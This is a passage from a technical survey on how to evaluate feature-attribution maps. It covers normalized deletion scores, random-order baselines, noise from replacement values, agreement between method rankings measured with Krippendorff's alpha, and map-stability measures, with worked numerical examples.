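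Finding the exact limits takes far fewer model runs, because the model's output depends on which features are missing, not the order of their removal. The model has to run only once for each subset of features, which means 4,096 runs for twelve features and about a million for twenty. A computer can then build up the best and worst orders step by step without running the model again.

For longer inputs, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which keeps only the B most promising partial orders:

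1. Start with an empty order.
2. Extend each order in the beam by every feature that it does not yet contain, and run the model on each result.
3. Keep the B orders with the largest total fall in output so far.
4. Repeat until all features are in the order.

A second search keeps the smallest falls to find the lower limit. The two searches together take about B × N² model runs. With a beam size (B) of 5 and 100 features (N), this is 50,000 runs, compared with 100 for an ordinary AOPC. On BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, the searches took about a minute on a powerful graphics processor. They took about ten minutes for each text of 512 tokens (words or parts of words), the longest that BERT accepts.

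Beam search can miss the true limits because it discards orders that start badly. In the OR model, removing any single feature has no effect, so x₁ and x₂ score no better than x₃ and x₄ at the first step. If the search keeps only x₃, or only x₃ and x₄, it then removes the weaker pair and ends with an upper limit of 0.40 instead of 0.60. A perfect map with an AOPC of 0.60 would then get a normalized score of 3.7, although the maximum is supposed to be 1. With a beam size of 4, the search keeps all four features at the first step and finds the right limit.

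Edin and colleagues recommend doubling the beam size until two doublings in a row barely change the limits. A size of 5 was enough for most of their datasets, but they needed 1,000 for the news articles in AG-News, although these texts are shorter than many of the reviews. They suspect that groups of words must be removed together before the prediction changes, but did not test this.

Time series are harder because they can contain so many values. One of Wei and colleagues' artificial series has 2,000, so a beam size of 5 would require 20 million model runs. Dividing each of its four channels into five segments of 100 steps leaves 20 features, which is few enough to compute the exact limits. But those limits then apply to a coarser map that ranks segments instead of points.

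### What normalization changes

Edin and colleagues applied eight attribution methods to twelve language models and compared the rankings before and after normalization. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. A value of 1 means that normalization did not change the order of any pair.

| Dataset | Ranking of models, comprehensiveness | Ranking of models, sufficiency | Ranking of methods, comprehensiveness | Ranking of methods, sufficiency |
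|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The ranking of methods changed little on any dataset, but the ranking of models often changed a lot, especially on sufficiency. SNLI is an exception, but Edin and colleagues list only three models for it, so few pairs could change places. They found eleven earlier studies that compare unnormalized scores across models, and think those studies' conclusions may need revision.

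Normalization can never change which of two maps is better on a single input, because it subtracts the same number from both scores and divides both by the same number. It can only change the ranking of averages, by giving more weight to inputs with a narrow attainable range. Suppose two methods explain two inputs:

| | Attainable range | Method P | Method Q | P, normalized | Q, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
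| Input 1 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Input 2 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Mean | | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.375 |

Method Q has the higher mean AOPC, but method P has the higher mean after normalization. P's advantage comes from an input on which changing the order changes the AOPC by at most 0.1. If that range were only 0.01, a tiny fluctuation in the model's output could move the normalized score from 0 to 1. If every order gives the same AOPC, the normalized score is undefined because the formula divides by zero. Researchers should therefore report the width of the range along with the normalized score.

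Large differences between models remained after normalization. On the longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method had a normalized comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, both trained on film reviews. A lower maximum possible score therefore does not fully explain the difference. Edin and colleagues suggest that most attribution methods make simplifying assumptions, such as that features are independent, which the RoBERTa model may violate more often.

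### A random order for every input

A comparison that needs less computation is to repeat the deletion test on the same input with the features in random order. If the map beats all of 99 random orders, its ranking of the features is probably better than random, because a map no better than random would do this only 1% of the time.

*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, 2026) uses this kind of baseline and shows how much an average can leave out. It tests explanations of a neural network that forecasts the sales of individual products in individual grocery shops. For 30 randomly chosen sales series, Kechyn measured how much faster the forecast changed when the highest-ranked inputs were removed first than when inputs were removed in random order. The mean gap was 0.217, with a p-value of about 0.00003, so the attribution maps were clearly better than random on average.

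But the standard deviation across series was 0.24, larger than the mean. If the gaps followed a normal distribution, the map would have done worse than the random order on about 18% of the series. For the insertion test, with a mean of 0.271 and a standard deviation of 0.44, the figure would be 27%. Kechyn warns against concluding that the method explains every series equally well. Some of the spread may also come from the random orders, because a single random order can score unusually high or low by chance. Averaging over many orders would reduce this part of the spread.

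A random order gives the score expected by chance, but not how much better a map could have done. Judging that requires the attainable range, or at least one order known to work well. Suppose the map's AOPC is 0.10 for three electrocardiograms.

| Recording | Map | Mean of random orders | Best order found | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.80 | the map missed the evidence |
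| 2 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 | the map is good, but the prediction is hard to disturb |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | order hardly matters, so the test cannot judge the map |

Candidates for the best order can come from any attribution method, as well as from beam search. Jia and colleagues compared the usual method for each of their networks with random orders and with RISE. RISE blanks out random parts of an image thousands of times and scores each pixel by the model's average confidence when that pixel is visible. The table gives mean deletion areas over 198 wafers, where lower is better.

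| Network | Usual method | Random order | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny (Attention Rollout) | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 |
| Swin-Tiny (Grad-CAM) | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 |
| ResNet18 with CBAM (Grad-CAM) | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 |
| DenseNet-121 (Grad-CAM) | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 |

RISE shows that, on average, Grad-CAM's poor result for DenseNet-121 came from its maps. The predictions were not hard to disturb, since removing pixels in a better order lowered the area under the score curve to 0.130. The same comparison could be made for each wafer.

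RISE is not always a good reference. On photographs of manufactured objects, it did worse than Grad-CAM for all three networks on which Jia and colleagues used both. For DenseNet-121, RISE had an area of 0.938, against 0.671 for Grad-CAM. Using the best of several orders as the reference is safer.

Another option is to compare the map's ranking with its reverse. Baer and colleagues use the degradation score, which is the average difference between the model's probability when the lowest-ranked features are removed first and when the highest-ranked are removed first. The score is positive if the map puts the features in a useful order. A score near 0 can mean either that the map is uninformative or that the order of removal doesn't affect the model's probability for this input. The size of the score also depends on the model. It is 0.25 for one of the two linear models and 0.55 for the other,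 although both maps are perfect.

In images and time series, random orders scatter the corruption over the whole input, so the out-of-distribution problem can lower the score and make a good map look no better than random. For a time series, one could instead shift the whole map by a random number of steps, which would keep the shape of the corruption but change its location.

### When features interact

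The attainable range is based on the most damaging order as the ideal, but a correct map does not always produce that order, as the OR and AND models show. With all features off as the baseline, both models have Shapley values of 0.35 each for x₁ and x₂ and 0.15 each for x₃ and x₄. The table compares the order these values give with the average over all 24 possible orders.

| Model | AOPC of the Shapley order | Average AOPC of all orders | Shapley order, normalized | Average of all orders, normalized |
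|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model 1 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Linear model 2 | 0.90 | 0.625 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| OR model | 0.60 | 0.417 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| AND model | 0.85 | 0.833 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

For the linear models, normalization works as intended, and both correct maps score 1. For the AND model, the exact Shapley values score only 0.73, and a third of all removal orders score higher. The Shapley order removes x₁ and x₂ first because they have the highest values. But once x₁ is gone, x₂ contributes nothing, and removing x₃ would reduce the output more. The map is still correct, but it measures something different from what the deletion test measures.

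The last column shows that a normalized score also needs a random baseline. A score of 0.6 would be better than chance for the OR model but worse than chance for the AND model.

On the sufficiency test, which removes the lowest-ranked features first, the Shapley order is ideal for the AND model but not for the OR model, where it scores 0.40 against a best possible 0.325. No order is best on both tests for the OR model. The best comprehensiveness score requires removing both features of the stronger pair at the start, while the best sufficiency score requires keeping one of them until the end and removing the other before the weaker pair is gone.

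Other measures, such as sensitivity-n, have related problems. Edin and colleagues discuss this measure, which checks whether the attribution scores of a group of features add up to the change in output when the whole group is removed. Suppose a model returns 1 if x₁ or x₂ is on, and both are on. Removing either feature alone changes nothing, so each score should be 0. Removing both lowers the output by 1, so the scores should also add up to 1, which is impossible if each is 0.

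The search for the limits tries thousands of corrupted inputs and keeps the ones with the most extreme results. Some of these results may be extreme because the model behaves erratically on unnatural inputs. If so, the upper limit would be higher than any sensible explanation could reach, and a correct map would look mediocre.

A normalized score near 1 is therefore good evidence that the map ranks features in a damaging order. A low score is weaker evidence against the map, unless we know that the features contribute roughly independently.

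### Chance in the replacement values

With random replacement values, running the same test twice on the same input and map gives two different score drops. Wei and colleagues report the variation between their five repetitions only for scores that summarise a whole dataset. Most of this randomness averages out in those scores, but not in the score drop for a single input.

In the general framework of Shanklin and colleagues, most faithfulness measures are averages over a distribution of comparisons between the original input and altered ones. A test with one set of random values is a sample of size one from that distribution. Repeating the test with new random values shows how far it can be trusted, and splits the variance of the score drops into two parts:

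total variance = variance within inputs + variance between inputs

Suppose a researcher tests four inputs with four sets of random replacement values each. The score drops for a single input vary because of the replacement values. The drops vary between inputs because the attribution maps differ in quality and because some predictions are harder to disturb than others.

| Input | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Mean | Variance |
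|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.003 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.087 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.033 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.05 | 0.003 |

The variance within inputs is the average of the last column, 0.032. The variance of the four means is 0.125, which includes some noise because each mean comes from only four draws. Subtracting 0.032 / 4 leaves 0.117 for the variance between inputs. The total variance of a single draw is therefore 0.117 + 0.032 = 0.149, and about 21% of it is due to chance.

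A researcher who had made only the first draw and used a failure threshold of 0.2 would have counted two failures, B and D. The means show that D's small drop persists across draws, while B's was due to chance. D's map may still be correct if the prediction for D is hard to change, but repeating the draws can't show whether it is.

The number of draws needed depends on the input. For input B, the drop has a standard deviation of 0.29 between draws, so it takes about 35 draws to estimate the mean drop with a standard error of 0.05. For input A, two draws are enough. When comparing a map with a random order, researchers can use fewer runs by drawing one random value for each point and using the same values for both orders. Much of the noise then affects both results equally and cancels out in the difference.

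The map may also be partly random. Kechyn's method compares each series with a random sample of other series, and repeating the evaluation with five different samples gave mean deletion gaps between 0.216 and 0.263. The average was fairly steady, but Kechyn does not report how much the result for any one series changed. Fully repeating the evaluation of such a method requires recomputing the map as well as drawing new replacement values.

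## Does the method that is best on average also win on individual inputs?

The method with the best average score often does not win on individual inputs. In tests on photographs, the ranking of attribution methods changes a lot from image to image, so that method can score lower than another on many images. But the difference may be very small, and then it hardly matters which of the two is used.

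### Measuring agreement between rankings

Researchers run the deletion test on every input, rank the methods separately for each, and measure how well the rankings agree. The usual statistic is Krippendorff's alpha, which was designed for studies in which several people rate the same things. Here, the inputs take the place of the raters:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

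Alpha is 1 if the ranking is the same on every input, about 0 if the rankings agree no better than chance, and negative if they systematically disagree.

Suppose three methods produce these score drops on four inputs:

| | Method P | Method Q | Method R | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.10 | P, Q, R |
| Input 2 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Q, P, R |
| Input 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | Q, P, R |
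| Input 4 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.45 | R, P, Q |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.31 | P, Q, R |

The observed disagreement is the average squared difference between a method's ranks on two different inputs. P's ranks are 1, 2, 2 and 2. Four inputs form six pairs, and P's squared differences add up to 3. Q's add up to 11 and R's to 12, so the total is 26 over 18 pairs, an average of 1.444. The disagreement expected by chance is the average squared difference between any two of the 12 ranks in the table. Those ranks form 66 pairs, and their squared differences add up to 96, an average of 1.455. Alpha is therefore 1 − 1.444 / 1.455 ≈ 0.01.

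P has by far the highest mean but wins on only one input. A high alpha would not guarantee that it wins more often. If the drops on input 4 were 0.40 for P, 0.50 for Q and 0.30 for R, alpha would rise to 0.77 and P would still have the highest mean, but Q would win on three of the four inputs. Alpha measures how well the rankings on different inputs agree with each other, so it can be high even when most of them differ from the ranking by mean. The method with the best mean is guaranteed to win on every input only when alpha is 1.

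The scale is also stricter than it looks. Suppose there are only two methods and very many inputs, and the better method wins on a share p of them. Two randomly chosen inputs have different winners with probability 2p(1 − p), compared with ½ by chance, so

alpha = 1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

| Share of inputs on which the better method wins | Alpha |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.04 |
| 70% | 0.16 |
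| 80% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.64 |

Researchers often consider rankings unreliable if alpha is below 0.65. With two methods, alpha falls just below that threshold even when one method wins on 90% of inputs. With more than two methods, alpha doesn't correspond to a win rate as simply, but when there are many inputs, it is approximately the average rank correlation between the method rankings for two inputs.

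### One network and 10,000 photographs

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) introduced this use of alpha in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and it classified 86% of the 10,000 test images correctly. They explained its predictions with DeepSHAP, the size of the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the pixel value, and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes relevance back through the network layer by layer. For comparison, they added an edge detector, which marks outlines in the image without using the network.

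They then replaced up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels in each image with either the dataset's average colour or random colours. They computed AOPC both with the most relevant pixels replaced first and with the least relevant replaced first. They also used a measure, here called pixel correlation, that compares each pixel's attribution score with the effect of changing that pixel alone.

The table gives alpha for the rankings on all 10,000 images.

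| Measure | Average colour | Random colours | Average colour, no edge detector | Random colours, no edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first, 20 pixels | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Most relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Least relevant first, 20 pixels | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Least relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

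The highest value, 0.48, is well below 0.65. Its 99.9% confidence interval is 0.46 to 0.50, so a larger sample would not have raised it to 0.65. The value is also partly due to the edge detector, which usually ranked low when the most relevant pixels were removed first. Without the edge detector, the value is 0.37, which is the relevant figure for a user choosing among the four real methods.

Replacing pixels with random colours lowered alpha at every step when the most relevant pixels were replaced first, but raised it when the least relevant were replaced first. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that the randomness of the colours explains the fall, but they find the rise hard to understand.

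They also found that the average correlation between two methods' scores across images ranged from 0.13 for pixel correlation to 0.67 for the most-relevant-first test. An image that scored well with one method on the most-relevant-first test tended to score well with the others. One would expect this if some predictions are easier to disturb than others, regardless of the attribution map.

A good map should give a high AOPC when the most relevant pixels are removed first and a low AOPC when the least relevant are removed first. For DeepSHAP, however, the two scores had a correlation of 0.77. Images with a large fall in the prediction score on one test tended to have a large fall on the other, so much of the variation probably reflects how fragile the prediction was. For the other three methods, the correlation was between 0.16 and 0.53. Pixel correlation was only weakly related to the most-relevant-first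 score, with values from 0 to 0.34.

The network's confidence also affected the results. It classified 59% of the images with a confidence above 0.99. DeepSHAP and gradient times input, which can both give negative scores, did worse than a random order when the least relevant pixels went first. On the 1,600 images with a confidence of 0.8 or less, they did better than random. Very confident predictions also leave little room for the maps' results to differ, which may partly explain why alpha was so low after only 20 pixels.

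Tomsett and colleagues stress that they tested one model on one task. They present their results as an example showing that faithfulness measures can be unreliable, not as a general finding, and advise users to repeat the checks on their own data and model.

### Other datasets and measures

In the largest follow-up, *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) applied 14 attribution methods to 256 correctly classified images from each of eight datasets and scored the maps with more than a dozen measures. Alpha was low for most measures. It tended to be highest on the two datasets of small greyscale images, but it did not fall consistently as images became larger. No measure had the highest alpha on every dataset.

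The most consistent measure on large photographs was a test that the researchers could use only on those images. They pasted a patch designed to change the network's prediction into each photograph and checked whether the map highlighted the patch. The test has a known answer, which may explain the better agreement. But it also favours methods with coarse maps, which easily cover a compact patch, and this kind of bias raises alpha too. Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP did much better on the test than the other methods.

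Gevaert and colleagues also counted how often one method beat another, which is easier to interpret. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP beat DeepLIFT on 60 to 80% of the images for most measures. With only these two methods, those win rates would give an alpha between 0.04 and 0.36. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, DeepLIFT beat DeepSHAP on most images for almost all measures, although DeepSHAP takes much more computation.

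Changing how a model is trained can raise alpha. In 2023, researchers trained image classifiers on perturbed images and used focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the model already classifies confidently. Rankings became more consistent across several measures, datasets and attribution methods. This fits the suspicion that overconfident predictions and unfamiliar corrupted images cause some of the disagreement. These training changes do not help a clinician whose model is already in use.

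Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, tested maps without corrupting images. They arranged four photographs in a square, two from the class to be explained and two from other classes. Precision is the share of a map's positive scores that falls on the two photographs of the target class, where a good map should put them. The table gives alpha for the precision rankings of eight methods on two networks.

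| Photographs in the square | ResNet50 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and sports cars | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Random ImageNet classes | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Two similar breeds of mountain dog | 0.25 | 0.14 |

Two of the ResNet50 values are above 0.65, so agreement is not always low. But agreement depends on the network and falls sharply when the network has trouble telling the classes apart. The test is doubtful for similar dog breeds, because a photograph of one breed may contain real evidence for the other.

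High agreement can also be misleading. Fresz and colleagues computed a second measure, sensitivity, which is the share of the attribution on the target photographs that is positive. On the mountain dogs, the alpha for four methods on ResNet50 was 0.98 for sensitivity but only 0.24 for precision. A likely reason is that one of the four methods hardly ever gives negative scores, so it does well on sensitivity whatever the photographs show.

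Even a consistent measure may not capture what doctors need. *Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026) examined seven measures and eight attribution methods on brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and ADNI, a study of Alzheimer's disease. Many common measures had almost no correlation with anatomical evidence or radiologists' judgements, and the type of network often distorted their scores. The only measure that did well throughout was the similarity between maps when the same network is retrained from different random starting values. The paper calls this "robustness", which is another meaning of the word. However, agreement with anatomy doesn't prove that a map is faithful. If a network relied on a scanner artefact, a faithful map would highlight the artefact and agree poorly with anatomy.

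### Why the rankings differ

Random replacement values make the test noisy, and noise alone can reorder the methods. To measure this effect, researchers can repeat the test several times on each input, average the results and compute alpha again. If alpha rises substantially, noise caused part of the disagreement. Tomsett and colleagues did not do this for random colours. They considered repeated testing irrelevant because their methods and model always give the same output, but the random colours change between runs. Their alpha of 0.37 with the average colour cannot come from this noise, because that colour is the same in every run.

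Gevaert and colleagues repeated one measure, sensitivity-n, 100 times on the same images, removing new random groups of pixels each time. When they removed groups of larger image segments instead, the results varied much less between repetitions on large photographs, and alpha was higher. Part of the disagreement under the original measure therefore probably came from using a small number of random groups.

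Averaging does not remove systematic errors. If the replacement colour looks like evidence for one class, every repetition has the same error. Researchers can check for this by testing whether the same method wins on an input under a different replacement.

Near-ties also lower alpha, because a lead of 0.001 counts the same as a lead of 0.5 in a ranking. The simplest check is to measure how much one loses by always using the same method instead of the best one for each input. In the example with three methods, P loses 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05, an average of 0.05. Q loses 0.24 on average and R loses 0.34. P is therefore the safest choice by a wide margin, even though alpha is close to 0 and P wins only once.

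Published averages often differ only slightly between methods. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 attribution methods on ImageNet and ten medical datasets. In its supplement, the mean deletion areas for ResNet-50 on ImageNet are 0.055 for Integrated Gradients and 0.056 for Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals. The standard deviation across images is about 0.06 for each. With averages this close, one method could win narrowly on every image, or each could win by a lot on half of them. Researchers need the difference between the two areas on each image to tell these cases apart.

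Methods with equal averages can also differ on individual inputs when each result is a yes or no. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) tested explanations of neural networks that plan delivery routes. It changed the stop that each explanation ranked highest and recorded how often the network's next decision changed. Averaged over six versions of the network, the rates for the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT differed by at most 0.02, yet the methods highlighted different kinds of constraints on the route. If two methods each change half of the decisions, they may succeed on the same half or on opposite halves, and if the halves are opposite, their results differ on every decision despite equal averages.

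Some methods may suit some inputs better than others. Fresz and colleagues found that, on the squares of cats and cars, the precision scores of most pairs of methods were almost uncorrelated across images, so the methods tended to fail on different images. If this effect is real, the same method should keep winning on an input when the test is repeated with new random values. Ideally, its advantage would also follow a pattern that a user can recognise beforehand, such as the predicted class or the model's confidence. Researchers can look for such a pattern by computing alpha within each group of inputs. If alpha is much higher within the groups than over the whole dataset, different methods work best for different groups.

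The results of Kowsar and colleagues suggest that the best method differs between types of image. They ranked the methods by combining measures of faithfulness, localization and stability. For ResNet-50, SmoothGrad ranked first on eye scans, Guided Backpropagation on skin images, and the plain gradient on ultrasound. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. For a vision transformer, SmoothGrad came last overall and Grad-CAM first. These rankings are based on dataset averages, so they do not establish that the best method also varies between images of the same type. Some of the differences may also be due to chance, since the ultrasound dataset has only 156 test images.

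### One method for a dataset or one for each input

Much of the literature aims to choose one attribution method for each dataset. In *Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification*, Nguyen, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2024) corrupt the points that each method ranks highest and measure how far the accuracy of several classifiers falls. They recommend the method that causes the largest fall, averaged over the classifiers and four ways of replacing the points. Their recommendation therefore depends less on an arbitrary choice of classifier or replacement than the result of an ordinary deletion test does. But accuracy is measured over a group of inputs, so the result cannot show which method is best for one electrocardiogram. A fall in the accuracy of other classifiers is also only indirect evidence of which points a clinician's own model used.

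Gevaert and colleagues recommend first running a small pilot study to choose the measures. In their example with 64 ImageNet images, they discarded every measure with an alpha below 0.3. This rule is sensible if low alpha comes from noise. But if different methods really work best on different images, a measure that correctly detects this will also have a low alpha and be discarded. Repeating the test on the same images before applying the rule would reduce this risk.

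In their example, Grad-CAM beat DeepSHAP on most of the remaining measures but did clearly worse on two. They suggest that the two maps may contain complementary information, and that a developer could reasonably use only Grad-CAM because it needs much less computation.

The alternative is to choose a method for each input, most simply by running several methods, testing each map on that input and keeping the one with the largest score drop. The winning score overstates how good the chosen map is, because the map wins partly through lucky replacement values. If six maps are equally good and the test has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of the six scores will be about 0.13 too high on average. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the map with one set of random replacement values and scoring it with another.

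Even without noise, which method wins can depend on the measure, as in the four-feature example by Shanklin and colleagues. *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals* (2024) offers one way to handle this for counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would alter the prediction. Its procedure runs several methods on one input and removes the invalid results. It then removes any explanation that another one equals or beats on every criterion and beats on at least one. From the rest, it picks the explanation closest to an ideal point that combines the best value on each criterion. The same procedure could work for attribution maps, but the result would still depend on the researcher's choice of criteria and distance measure.

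Another approach, which takes less computation, is to predict when a method will fail. *Selective Explanations* (2024) starts with a fast explainer, a model trained to imitate a computationally intensive method, such as exact Shapley values, in a single run. For each input, it estimates how likely the fast explanation is to be poor and, if the risk is high, combines it with a slower one based on many runs of the model being explained. Only difficult inputs need the extra computation. But quality here means closeness to the method being imitated, so a prediction for which Shapley values are themselves misleading would not count as difficult.

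The clinician with one recording probably benefits from choosing a method specifically for it only if earlier tests on similar recordings found large, repeatable differences between methods. Otherwise, it makes more sense to start with the method that scores closest on average to the best method for each recording, and to test its map on the recording itself. If the map does no better than random orders, the clinician can try other methods. If one of them produces a much larger score drop, and does so again with new replacement values, the first map probably missed evidence that the model used.

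## How is the stability of one input's map tested under noise and everyday corruption?

The map for one electrocardiogram may pass a deletion test, while the map for a second recording with slightly different noise may highlight other heartbeats, even if the model returns the same diagnosis. A deletion test can't detect this change because it evaluates only one map per input.

A stability test compares an input's attribution map with the maps of slightly perturbed copies of that input. The result depends on how researchers perturb the input, how they measure similarity between the maps, and what they do when the model's prediction changes.

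### Comparing two maps

The simplest comparison treats each map as a list of numbers and computes the Euclidean distance between the lists, which is the square root of the summed squared differences. Average sensitivity is the mean distance between the original map and the maps of m perturbed copies:

average sensitivity = (1/m) × Σ ‖map of the input − map of copy i‖

A lower value means a more stable map. The maximum sensitivity mentioned earlier uses the largest distance instead of the mean.

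Suppose a map scores eight segments of an electrocardiogram, and two slightly noisy copies of the recording produce two more maps.

| Segment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Copy 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Copy 2 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

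The distances are 0.08 for copy 1 and 0.64 for copy 2, so the average sensitivity is 0.36. Doubling every score would double these distances, so researchers often use the order of the features instead when they compare methods whose scores have different scales.

Spearman's rank correlation uses the whole order. If d is the difference between a segment's ranks in the two maps and n is the number of segments, then

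rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

In copy 1, the order of the six weakest segments is reversed. The squared differences sum to 70, so the correlation is 1 − 420/504 = 0.17. In copy 2, segments 1 and 2 have swapped places with segments 3 and 4. The squared differences sum to 16, so the correlation is 0.81.

Top-k overlap compares only the k highest-ranked features in each map. One common version, the Jaccard index, divides the number of features in both top-k sets by the number in at least one of them. For the top two segments, the index is 1 for copy 1 and 0 for copy 2.

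| | Rank correlation | Top-2 overlap | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Copy 2 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.64 |

The clinician would hardly notice the change in copy 1, but copy 2 would draw their attention to the wrong part of the recording. Rank correlation is nevertheless lower for copy 1, because it gives the order of the unimportant segments as much weight as the order of the important ones. The problem can be worse for images, where most pixels may have scores close to zero.

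*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, a 2026 paper on why SHAP can give several explanations for one prediction, warns that explanations can look stable when compared by the size of their scores, even though the top-ranked features change.

### Measures for images

Top-k overlap is strict for images, because a highlighted pixel that moves by one position counts as a miss. In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024) therefore count a top pixel as a match if it lies close to a top pixel of the other map. In one photograph of a flower, only 14% of the top 1,000 pixels stayed the same after a perturbation designed to change the map, but 62% of the original top pixels were within two positions, in each direction, of a top pixel in the new map. On two datasets of small greyscale images, allowing a shift of one position raised the average match from about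 40% to over 90%.

This tolerance also makes chance matches more likely. With a margin of two positions, each pixel can match any of the 25 positions in the square around it, so 1,000 scattered pixels can cover 25,000 positions, about half of a 224 by 224 image. Two unrelated maps whose top pixels are scattered could then match on almost half of those pixels.

The structural similarity index (SSIM), which researchers first used to judge image quality, compares the maps in small windows and averages the results. For one window, with mean scores μ₁ and μ₂, variances σ₁² and σ₂², and covariance σ₁₂, it is

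SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂))

SSIM is 1 for identical windows. The constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero and are typically 0.0001 and 0.0009 when the scores run from 0 to 1.

The constants in SSIM matter when a few extreme pixels squeeze all other scores into a narrow band. Suppose the scores in a window have the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.01 in both maps, but are uncorrelated. The SSIM is then 0.0009 / (0.0002 + 0.0009) = 0.82. A high SSIM can therefore mean that both maps are nearly flat in most places, even if their details are unrelated.

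Dembinsky and colleagues list over ten further measures, including cosine similarity and the earth mover's distance, which measures how far the scores would have to move to turn one map into the other. Whichever measure researchers choose, they need to know what value it gives for unrelated maps. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* estimates these baselines by randomisation.

### Relative stability

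In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) argue that the map should change if the model behaves differently on a perturbed input. In their example, a small neural network predicts the same class for an input and all its perturbed copies, but some copies produce internal activations that resemble those of the other class.

They propose three measures, which all divide the relative change in the map by a change in something else:

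| Measure | The change in the map is divided by |
|---|---|
| Relative input stability | the relative change in the input |
| Relative representation stability | the relative change in the activations of a hidden layer |
| Relative output stability | the change in the model's logits |

Each measure takes the largest ratio among the perturbed copies. Despite their names, higher values mean less stability.

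The invented classifier with two blood markers shows how the measures differ. Its correct map switches from one marker to the other at a heart rate of 100, while the output stays the same. The input and output measures are both very high there because the map changes a lot while the input and output barely change. If a neural network implemented this rule with separate groups of neurons for the two markers, its hidden activations would also change a lot, so the representation measure would be much lower. Only the representation measure allows for a correct map that changes sharply here, and it requires access to the model's internals.

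Tiny scores can dominate the relative change in the map, because Agarwal and colleagues divide the change in each feature's score by its original score. Suppose a map gives 0.5 to one feature and 0.001 to another. Halving the first score is a relative change of 0.5, but raising the second by just 0.01 is a relative change of 10, which is twenty times as large.

Agarwal and colleagues tested six attribution methods and a random assignment of scores on three datasets, one each on credit risk, bail and income. They drew 100 test cases from each dataset and perturbed each case 50 times. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad was the most stable on the representation and output measures, by 12.7% on average.

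### Keeping the prediction fixed

An attribution map explains one prediction. If noise changes a diagnosis from "malignant" to "benign", the new map explains a different prediction and should look different. Counting that difference as instability would mistake the model's sensitivity to noise for a flaw in the attribution method.

The simplest remedy is to discard every perturbed copy that changes the predicted class. Agarwal and colleagues include this condition in their formulas, and *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) compares an image only with noisy versions that leave the prediction unchanged.

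But the predicted class can stay the same while the model's confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.40. Some of the evidence then no longer contributes to the prediction, so a faithful map may have to change. *Rethinking Robustness* therefore also requires the logit of that class to stay within a limit δ of its original value. Its measure, Output Similarity-based Robustness, is the average Euclidean distance between the original map and the maps of images that meet this condition.

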